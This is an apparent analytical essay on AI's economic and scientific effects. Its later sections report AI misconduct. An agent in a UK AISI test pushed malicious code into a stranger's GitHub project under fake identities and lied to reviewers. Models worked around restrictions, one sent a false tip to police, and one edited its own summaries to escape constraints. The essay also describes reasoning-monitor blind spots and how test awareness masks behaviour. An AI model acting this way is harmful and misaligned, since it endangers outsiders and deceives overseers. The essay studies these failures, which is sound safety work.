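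Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or nearly a hundred projects, up from six. Two other recent models in its table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles real professional work. These projects are long and varied and have no answer key, yet AI improved enormously at them in a year. The gap between checkable and open-ended work looks narrower here than they describe.

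People who expect AI to change society slowly can point out that the Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues, leaves out much of what makes jobs hard to automate. It has no projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and none where the results take months to appear. The briefs are also unusually complete, because they came from freelancers who had already done the work. Many office workers don't get such complete briefs, and finding out what their boss wants is a large part of their job.

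The index also measures what AI can do, whether or not anybody uses it, so it is useful to compare with employment figures. AI's score has risen more than sixteenfold. If new capabilities quickly changed the economy, there should be some sign of it in the number of people with jobs.

### Young workers in three countries

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people. The researchers ranked occupations by how far a language model could do their tasks, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

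Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young workers rather than from job losses. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

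Whether AI caused this is still in dispute. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), and other critics blamed remote work or overhiring at technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has widened from 15% to 19% since July 2025, long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, not to help them do the tasks better. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect than the payroll data.

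In France, economists at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris counted new hires instead of jobs. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. That gap is 20.8 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for people over 50. Hires of all kinds show a similar gap, so employers weren't simply switching to temporary contracts.

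A 28% fall in hiring is a much smaller change than a 28% fall in employment, since most people in a job were hired years ago. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the firms using AI most intensively showed no statistically significant fall in total employment compared with others. The economists didn't measure how heavily firms used AI until early 2026, long after the hiring gap opened, so they can't say which caused the other.

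Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that Statistics Canada found hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29 fell by about 6% in the jobs where AI could most easily replace people, and by about 18% in jobs with little exposure to AI. If AI were the main cause of the decline, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs most exposed to it.

| | United States | France | Canada |
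|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Measure | Number employed | Permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| More exposed jobs | Down 11% | Down 28.3% | From 3.2% to 3.0% |
| Less exposed jobs | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

The Canadian figures come from a survey and include teenagers with jobs in shops and restaurants, so a modest effect on new graduates could easily go undetected. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's authors, also pointed to American tariffs and swings in immigration, which make it hard to isolate any effect of AI. The most likely explanation for all three results is that AI is one of several causes of weak hiring of young people and has so far pushed few experienced workers out of their jobs.

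Shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave fits the slow view quite well. A firm that loses 5% of its staff each year and replaces none of them takes more than 13 years to shrink by half. It takes even longer if people stay because nobody else is hiring. This may be happening in France, where permanent contracts in jobs exposed to AI now end 23% less often for people in their twenties. This gradual change causes little alarm, but it could eventually leave employers short of experienced people, as with the hypothetical law firms that stopped taking trainees, even though no employer wanted this.

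### AI that does the adopting

AGI could do nearly all the mental work of redesigning a factory and training its workers, which an electric motor could not. It could write the software that connects it to a company's records, interview staff about how they work, redraft procedures and answer questions at any hour. If this work is what slows the spread of new technology, AGI would spread faster than electricity did, and the historical comparison would be a poor guide.

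In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra suggested that AI systems might get better at carrying skills over from one setting to another, and would then need less trial and error in the real world. Narayanan answered that much of the learning has to happen inside organisations. *Lab vs. Life*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, asks whether developers can build AGI in isolation from the outside world. In the *AI 2027* scenario they can, because the crucial improvements all happen inside one company.

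How much time AI could save depends on what the time goes on. Say a hospital needs ten years to adopt a diagnostic system, with three years to develop the product, three to reorganise the wards and retrain staff, and four for trials and approval. If AI does the first two parts ten times faster, the total is

0.3 + 0.3 + 4 = 4.6 years.

That is less than half as long, but even much greater intelligence could not cut it below four years unless the regulator changed the rules or somebody found a quicker kind of trial. An online retailer with the same six years of development and reorganisation, but no need for approval, would finish in about seven months. New companies might be quicker still, since they have no old procedures to replace.

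The reply holds for much of the economy, but not where someone has to give permission or wait for a patient to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect different sectors to change at different speeds. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay that otherwise rejects their view, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035. That may be too generous if AGI arrives before 2030, because office work makes up a large share of employment in rich countries and much of it needs no regulator's approval.

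The evidence so far can't settle the argument, because a fast transition would also start slowly. By 2030 it should be easier to tell which side is right, if AI keeps improving. Suppose the best system completes 90% of the Remote Labor Index by 2028. If there are still as many experienced accountants and programmers two years later, and rich economies are growing no faster, then Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the bottlenecks. If the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among 22-year-olds has spread to 45-year-olds, firms are dismissing staff instead of just not hiring, and output per worker is growing by 5% a year, then AI is probably speeding up its own adoption. A more direct measure would be how long hospitals, banks and tax offices take to go from buying an AI system to relying on it. A fall from five years to six months would be strong evidence against the comparison with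 electricity, even if economic growth hadn't yet risen. But if AI gets stuck at 50% on the index, a stable labour market in 2030 would be only weak evidence that AI spreads slowly, because employers would have had less capable systems to adopt.

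## The benefits Dario Amodei forecasts

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that experiments, laws and habits will slow AI's effects on the world, but he still expects AI to defeat most diseases within about a decade. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes what the first five to ten years after very capable AI arrives might look like if everything goes right. Amodei researched biology and neuroscience before he turned to AI, so he knows the subjects he is most optimistic about.

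He also sells AI. In the essay, he said that he and Anthropic had mostly avoided talking about the benefits, partly because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists. One reader commenting under *Machines of Loving Grace* suspected him of choosing ideas that would help build "a positive narrative for AI", and complained that Anthropic had published nothing comparable on extinction. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), he repeated his forecast about disease in a November 2026 video for potential buyers of Anthropic's shares. His commercial interest is a good reason to check his argument step by step instead of relying on his expertise.

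### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", by which he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone for weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, separately or in teams. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

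To work out what such a country could achieve, Amodei uses the economic concept of marginal returns. An air force with more pilots than planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei applies the concept to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

How much greater intelligence speeds up a task depends on what else the task needs. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, however intelligent the researcher is. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test, because accelerators produce too little data. Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about twenty days. Laws and people's reluctance to change also limit progress, and Amodei thinks a well-behaved AI would respect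 these limits even if breaking the rules were quicker. The laws of physics are the only limit he calls absolute. AI might weaken the others over time, for example by inventing a test on cell cultures that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

Some readers thought Amodei's forecasts were far too cautious. They asked why AI would stop slightly above the level of the best humans. One expected that if AI beat top experts in 2027, an all-out effort could multiply the world's energy production ten-billion-fold by 2035. Amodei had already addressed the question in a footnote. He thought powerful AI would probably build even more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine because something other than intelligence would soon limit progress.

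### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's central claim is that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in these fields, with perhaps one major new tool a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, accounting for more than half. He thinks such discoveries would come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers, and that most other advances follow from these discoveries.

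His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, a million AI biologists could pursue many at once. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

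Hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Nobody keeps a list of the findings about bacteria that looked as promising as CRISPR but produced nothing useful. Scientists who have made one great discovery also get more money and better students, which helps them make another.

The step from ten times the discoveries to ten times the progress is weaker still. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of progress, and the other half continues at its old pace. Progress is then

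0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast,

and ten years bring 55 years' worth, which is just inside Amodei's range. But this assumes that a discovery is useful by itself. If turning it into a treatment takes as long as making it, a tenfold speed-up of discovery alone doesn't even double the overall pace, just as trials and approval held back the hospital that was adopting a diagnostic system.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the biology writer Niko McCarty replied to Amodei that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Biologists mostly can't predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. One laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket.

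McCarty also suggests remedies. A bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia divides every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as the standard laboratory species, and could save a day or two per experiment. Making DNA costs a two-hundredth of what it did in 2000, although the price has stopped falling. AI could help with such problems, since the "virtual biologist" Amodei has in mind would invent methods and run experiments as well as analyse data. But someone would have to build the faster laboratories first.

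### The other four areas

The first of Amodei's five areas is biology and physical health, and he becomes less confident as he moves away from it. *Dario Amodei’s Vision* (Losey, 2024) lists Amodei's main guesses about health and poverty.

| Area | What might follow within 5–10 years of powerful AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infections, an end to most cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's, lifespans of about 150 | Slow experiments and trials |
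| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness, and help with everyday anxiety or bad temper | The same, plus conditions that involve the brain's structure |
| Poverty | Better health in poor countries than rich countries had in 2024 | Corruption, weak institutions, people who refuse the technology |
| Peace and government | Stronger democracies, fairer courts, better public services | Autocrats can use AI too |
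| Work and meaning | A new way of sharing out wealth, with more time for relationships and projects | Nobody knows what the new economy would look like |

The 150-year lifespan is the least convincing of the medical forecasts. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, Amodei's reasons include drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by as much as 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. Even if the drugs worked as well in people as in rats, they would extend a life of 75 years to only about 112. Amodei concedes that nobody could confirm a doubled lifespan within ten years.

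Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace, since it improves propaganda and surveillance for whoever uses it. In 2024 he therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to get ahead by securing the supply of chips, developing AI quickly and keeping key equipment from its adversaries. According to Losey, the physicist Max Tegmark objected that this would set off a "suicide" race with China.

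### Mathematics, where checking is fast

Amodei's first example of what powerful AI could do was proving unsolved theorems, and AI can now do this. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, and according to Mowshowitz he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced [him] near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) used separate computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version released five days after the first.

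OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, shows how much AI can gain from working in parallel. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. In early December, OpenAI also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces.

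These successes were part of a wider trend. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post (djbinder, 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. At most 31 problems in those 34 years is less than one a year, while 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year, so the pace has risen at least seventyfold. That pace can't last long, because only 68 problems remain on the list. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI wasn't merely searching for counterexamples.

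Amodei's guess of a tenfold increase in discoveries now looks low for mathematics. The results support his view that a lack of ingenuity was holding back many discoveries. But mathematicians don't need cell cultures, volunteers or a regulator's permission, so they face hardly any of the limits he listed. Biologists do face those limits, so biology will almost certainly speed up less.

### Medicine, where checking is slow

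Rentosertib shows how long a drug can take to reach approval even when AI helped discover it. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug and is testing it against a disease that scars the lungs. On 9 September 2026 the company gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that normally comes before approval. It calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years, in late 2029 or 2030, if things go well. AI had finished its part of the discovery long before the trial began, and better AI will not let researchers see any sooner how these patients' lungs respond.

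Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2030 and designs a promising cancer drug within six months. Tests in cells and animals take a year, and the early human trials take two. If the Phase 3 trial and approval take as long as the investigator expects for rentosertib, the drug reaches patients between mid-2036 and mid-2037. To reach them by the end of 2035, it would have to enter Phase 3 within two or three years of AGI's arrival.

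Amodei thinks good drugs would get through clinical trials much faster. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug five times as effective needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients. He expects a very good drug to take about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts before one succeeds. If the invented cancer drug takes 18 months to design and test in the laboratory and then needs three one-year attempts in people, it is ready by mid-2034.

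His precedent is the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which regulators approved in nine months. Covid was an unusually good case, because infections were common and symptoms appeared within days, so researchers could soon tell whether a vaccine worked. A drug with a larger effect can be tested in a smaller trial, but slow diseases still take time to follow. A cancer patient may need years of follow-up before doctors know that the tumour won't return. Alzheimer's takes even longer because it develops over decades. A drug that stops it in fifty-year-olds might make no visible difference until they are seventy, unless regulators accept an earlier sign, such as a protein in the blood.

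If AGI arrives in 2030, a few outstanding treatments are plausible by 2035, mainly for illnesses that respond quickly to treatment. Cures for most major diseases by then are unlikely, since even Amodei's range of five to ten years would run from 2035 to 2040. Much of the new medicine in 2035 will probably come from the AI systems of the late 2020s, because drugs developed with them will have had time to get through trials.

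In July 2026 Amodei told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, as IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports. He blamed limits in current AI, in scientists' ability to use it and in research infrastructure.

### What success did to mathematicians and codes

Mathematics got the breakthroughs first and was among the first fields affected by their side effects. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

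Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and those who expect to leave may not do so. The AI companies did not set out to drive young people from mathematics, but if many do leave, there will be fewer mathematicians in twenty years who can understand what the machines have proved or decide which questions are worth asking.

Amodei considered whether people would find life meaningless once AI did everything better. He thought most would not, since hardly anyone is the best in the world at anything and people enjoy plenty of things they do badly. That may comfort an amateur who loves number theory, but a postdoc also needs a salary, and universities pay mathematicians largely for proving new results. Amodei admitted he found the economic problem harder than the problem of meaning.

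Better mathematics can also weaken security. Much encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For instance, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the answer is thought to take far too long to be practical. An AI that is good at finding faster methods of calculation may find one that breaks the encryption a bank or government relies on.

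Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, they wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models wouldn't help people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking agency, had asked both companies to pause this research, but the companies announced no pause.

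Anyone with the right software can check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but hardly anyone can check how serious these weaknesses are. Secrecy keeps the findings from attackers, but also from most of the engineers who would have to repair the systems. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

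### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his call on 12 September to slow AI progress. One was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

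Anthropic committed to only the first of Amodei's three steps, giving outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with governments helping where competition law stands in the way. The third would bring in authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei wanted to slow progress without halting it, and hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists uses for that time, including better testing and more research into how models work inside. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, that people who think they can control the speed at all are "deluding themselves".

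Someone can want the cures and also want to slow down. In 2024 Amodei forecast what could happen if everything goes right, and he warned in a footnote that the pace he described was close to the limit of what society could absorb. The constraints he identified even strengthen the case for slowing down, because they delay new medicines but not, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged, new cyberattacks.

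A delay would still lead to more deaths. If the cures would eventually save 40 million people a year, getting them two years later would mean 80 million more deaths, or 1% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only people alive now, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than one percentage point. That is a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near the 10% that AI researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey, though their figure also covered outcomes short of extinction. The delay would lead to fewer deaths if the timing of the cures depended on trials rather than AI, since trials already under way could continue while AI companies slowed down.

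Amodei did change his mind on two points. In 2024 he expected AI's work on improving itself to matter less than people imagined, but by 2026 it was his first reason for alarm. He might still be right that it will do little to speed up medicine, but he gave no hint of the danger in the footnote. He had also wanted democracies to develop AI quickly to stay ahead of their rivals. He still wants to preserve the American lead, which is hard to combine with a slower pace unless China slows down too or export controls hold it back.

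His dates, however, stayed the same. In 2024 he wrote that, if powerful AI came early, the medical advances might arrive in 7 to 12 years (2031 to 2036). In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, again 2031 to 2036, even though he asked for a slowdown of a year or two in the same essay. If trials continue at their present speed, most of the cures would have to be in Phase 3 by 2028 to arrive by 2031.

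In the video for investors two months later, he dropped most of the conditions. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In 2024 he had forecast only better treatment for heart disease, and had counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI. His warnings had also become part of the sales pitch, as he told the investors that the company that "gets the risks right" will be the one society trusts to deliver the benefits.

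## A test in which an AI agent attacked a real software project

One such risk had already appeared in a test of Anthropic's own technology. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, discovered that an AI agent had tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Nobody had asked the agent to attack the project. This is an example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. The agent was pursuing the goal AISI had set, so only its means were misaligned.

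### What the agent did

The institute tested how well models can break into computer networks by giving each agent a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute let the agents use the open internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Both choices were common practice, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

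In the worst run, the agent tried the permitted methods first and failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and looked for a suitable project. It chose one belonging to a developer who had nothing to do with the test. Attacking a target through software it relies on is called a supply-chain attack.

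The agent opened an account under a false identity and proposed a change containing malicious code. When another developer warned that the code was dangerous, the agent called it an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and then tried to put the malicious code back. It also used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer never did, and the agent kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* contrasts this with Anthropic's published rules for Claude, under which Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

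The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations across 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

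The attacks began on 25 July. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because a technical barrier prevented it.

Mistakes in the exercise contributed to the attack. Some agents' instructions wrongly put off limits a part of the network that the intended solution required, so those agents couldn't succeed without breaking the rules. But others targeted outsiders even when their instructions were correct. The institute had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. This fits Merton's second cause of unforeseen consequences, the assumption that what worked before will work again.

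### Telling the agent that its target was real

In August the institute couldn't say how far the agent had believed it was playing a game. The agent's written reasoning called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the organisers had invented them. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it.

UK AISI tested this in a study it announced in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). An agent on a long task regularly replaces its full record with a summary and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues had the model summarise the record up to the moment when the agent was about to submit the malicious code. They then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the agent continue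 from each version for up to 50 steps, with a simulator in place of the internet. They also gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in each of the 25 replays.

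The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". The agent still continued in three of 25 replays, which is alarming, but the instruction stopped it in the other 22. Telling it that a real person would suffer had made no measurable difference.

The researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the harm in separate conversations from the attacks, so some news reports were not quite right to say that it admitted the harm and then attacked anyway. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked, but it often didn't mention it during the task. Across the models in the study, 11–57% of the attacks included explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

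When the question of whether the maintainer was real did come up, Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to dismiss it. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it this question directly and identified 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in its answers. The most common, found in 90% of the answers, was that the project must be bait because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of the answers, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it was 2026. It also argued that the maintainer couldn't be an outsider because a proper exercise would never require an attack on one, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

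Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, and Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task. They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish, but they couldn't check this without access to Anthropic's training data.

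The replays all began with the attack well under way, and the summary still contained the agent's plan, so they tested whether the agent would stop an attack but not whether it would start one. XenoSpectrum reports that models which recognised the harm early attacked less often, but that once an attack had begun they almost never stopped.

### Newer models and the problem of being watched

To find out whether Mythos 5 was a special case, the institute built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent struggles with a security exercise and could attack an outsider instead. It ran eight models through them several times.

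| Model | Maker | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for holding back, when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
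| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 look much better, but they were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that somebody might be testing their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. The newer models' low attack rate may therefore mean that they won't attack strangers, or that they won't when they suspect a test.

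Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. Suppose it recognised 270 of them as tests and behaved well in those for that reason. Only the other 30 are evidence of what it does when it suspects nothing. A model that attacked in 5% of such cases would have a chance of

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

of getting through all 30 without an attack. A perfect score from 300 runs would then be weak evidence of good behaviour. If the model had recognised every test, the score would be no evidence at all of how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

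Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the simulator was making up its results. It may have attacked because it correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, in which case its 32% figure overstates the danger. Still, its instructions prohibited the attacks whether or not the victims were real.

### Anthropic's own assessment

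Anthropic published its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day as the institute's. It called the deception "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports. In Anthropic's replays, which started before the attack, Mythos 5 launched it 83% of the time, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models did so in 0–13% of replays. These results fill the gap in the institute's study by showing that Mythos 5 was unusually willing to start the attack as well as unwilling to stop.

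XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement, but the institute can't rule out that the models recognised they were being tested. Anthropic's opinion deserves some weight because it knows how it trained the models and the institute doesn't, but the published attack rates are consistent with either explanation.

Anthropic also argued that the safeguards on its generally available models would have flagged the behaviour. That may well be true of this attack, but such monitoring has limits. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. Järviniemi and colleagues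 recount that, in a case involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Most of those records didn't come from agents stuck on a security exercise with an open internet connection, so dividing four by 481 million would greatly understate the risk in that situation.

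### A false tip and a misplaced penalty

Claude also took unintended actions outside hacking exercises. On 9 October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had done so on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, both during tests and in the company's own work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

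In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune, the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 is far less capable than Mythos 5, but filling in a web form takes no special skill, so an agent with modest abilities can waste a detective's time if it has internet access and nobody is monitoring it.

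Penalising bad behaviour during training is the obvious remedy, but it can go wrong, as Google showed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October. Its engineers meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting credit for a task without doing it properly. They accidentally also applied the penalty to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

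An inspector who looked for shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have missed about one in nine before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards. The number she found would also have dropped sharply, so she might well have reported that the training was a success. The penalty reduced the number of shortcuts, but it also unintentionally made the remaining ones harder to detect.

Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. In the Mythos 5 case, Järviniemi and colleagues could not have understood the attack without reading the agent's reasoning. If Anthropic trained Claude never to write that a target is "presumably staged", investigators of a later attack might find nothing in the reasoning to explain it.

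Written records can be unreliable even without such a penalty. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that edited the summaries it used to continue its work, so as to "disregard its normal constraints". OpenAI found 27 instances of this.

### From a failed attack to AGI

Greater ability would remove much of what limited the damage. When Mythos 5 held back in the 100 scenarios, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, such as a website that wouldn't let it open an account. A more skilful agent would meet fewer of these, and its malicious code might get past the reviewers. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, with attack rates of 0%, 7% and 32% in order of release. GPT-5.5's 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles. The later Claude models don't fit the pattern, so ability alone doesn't make a model attack,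 though it does make a willing model more likely to succeed.

Autonomy adds to the danger because AGI systems could carry out so many tasks that even rare failures would add up. If they carried out 100 million tasks a day, and one in a million led to something like the GitHub attack, there would be 100 attacks a day, even though the systems would pass almost any test. If nobody read the work until it was finished, most of these attacks would be over before anyone noticed.

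dpa-AFX's *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) describes how researchers disagreed, after a similar incident at OpenAI, about whether to respond mainly with stronger barriers or with better training. Barriers are the more reliable remedy for tests, because an agent with no route to GitHub can't attack anyone there, however it reasons. Kumari reports that about 400 scientists have called for developers to keep new frontier models off external networks at first. But an AGI that does a lawyer's or a buyer's job needs email, accounts and permission to deal with strangers. As people give it more work, they can rely less on isolating it, and more depends on how it treats the people it can reach.

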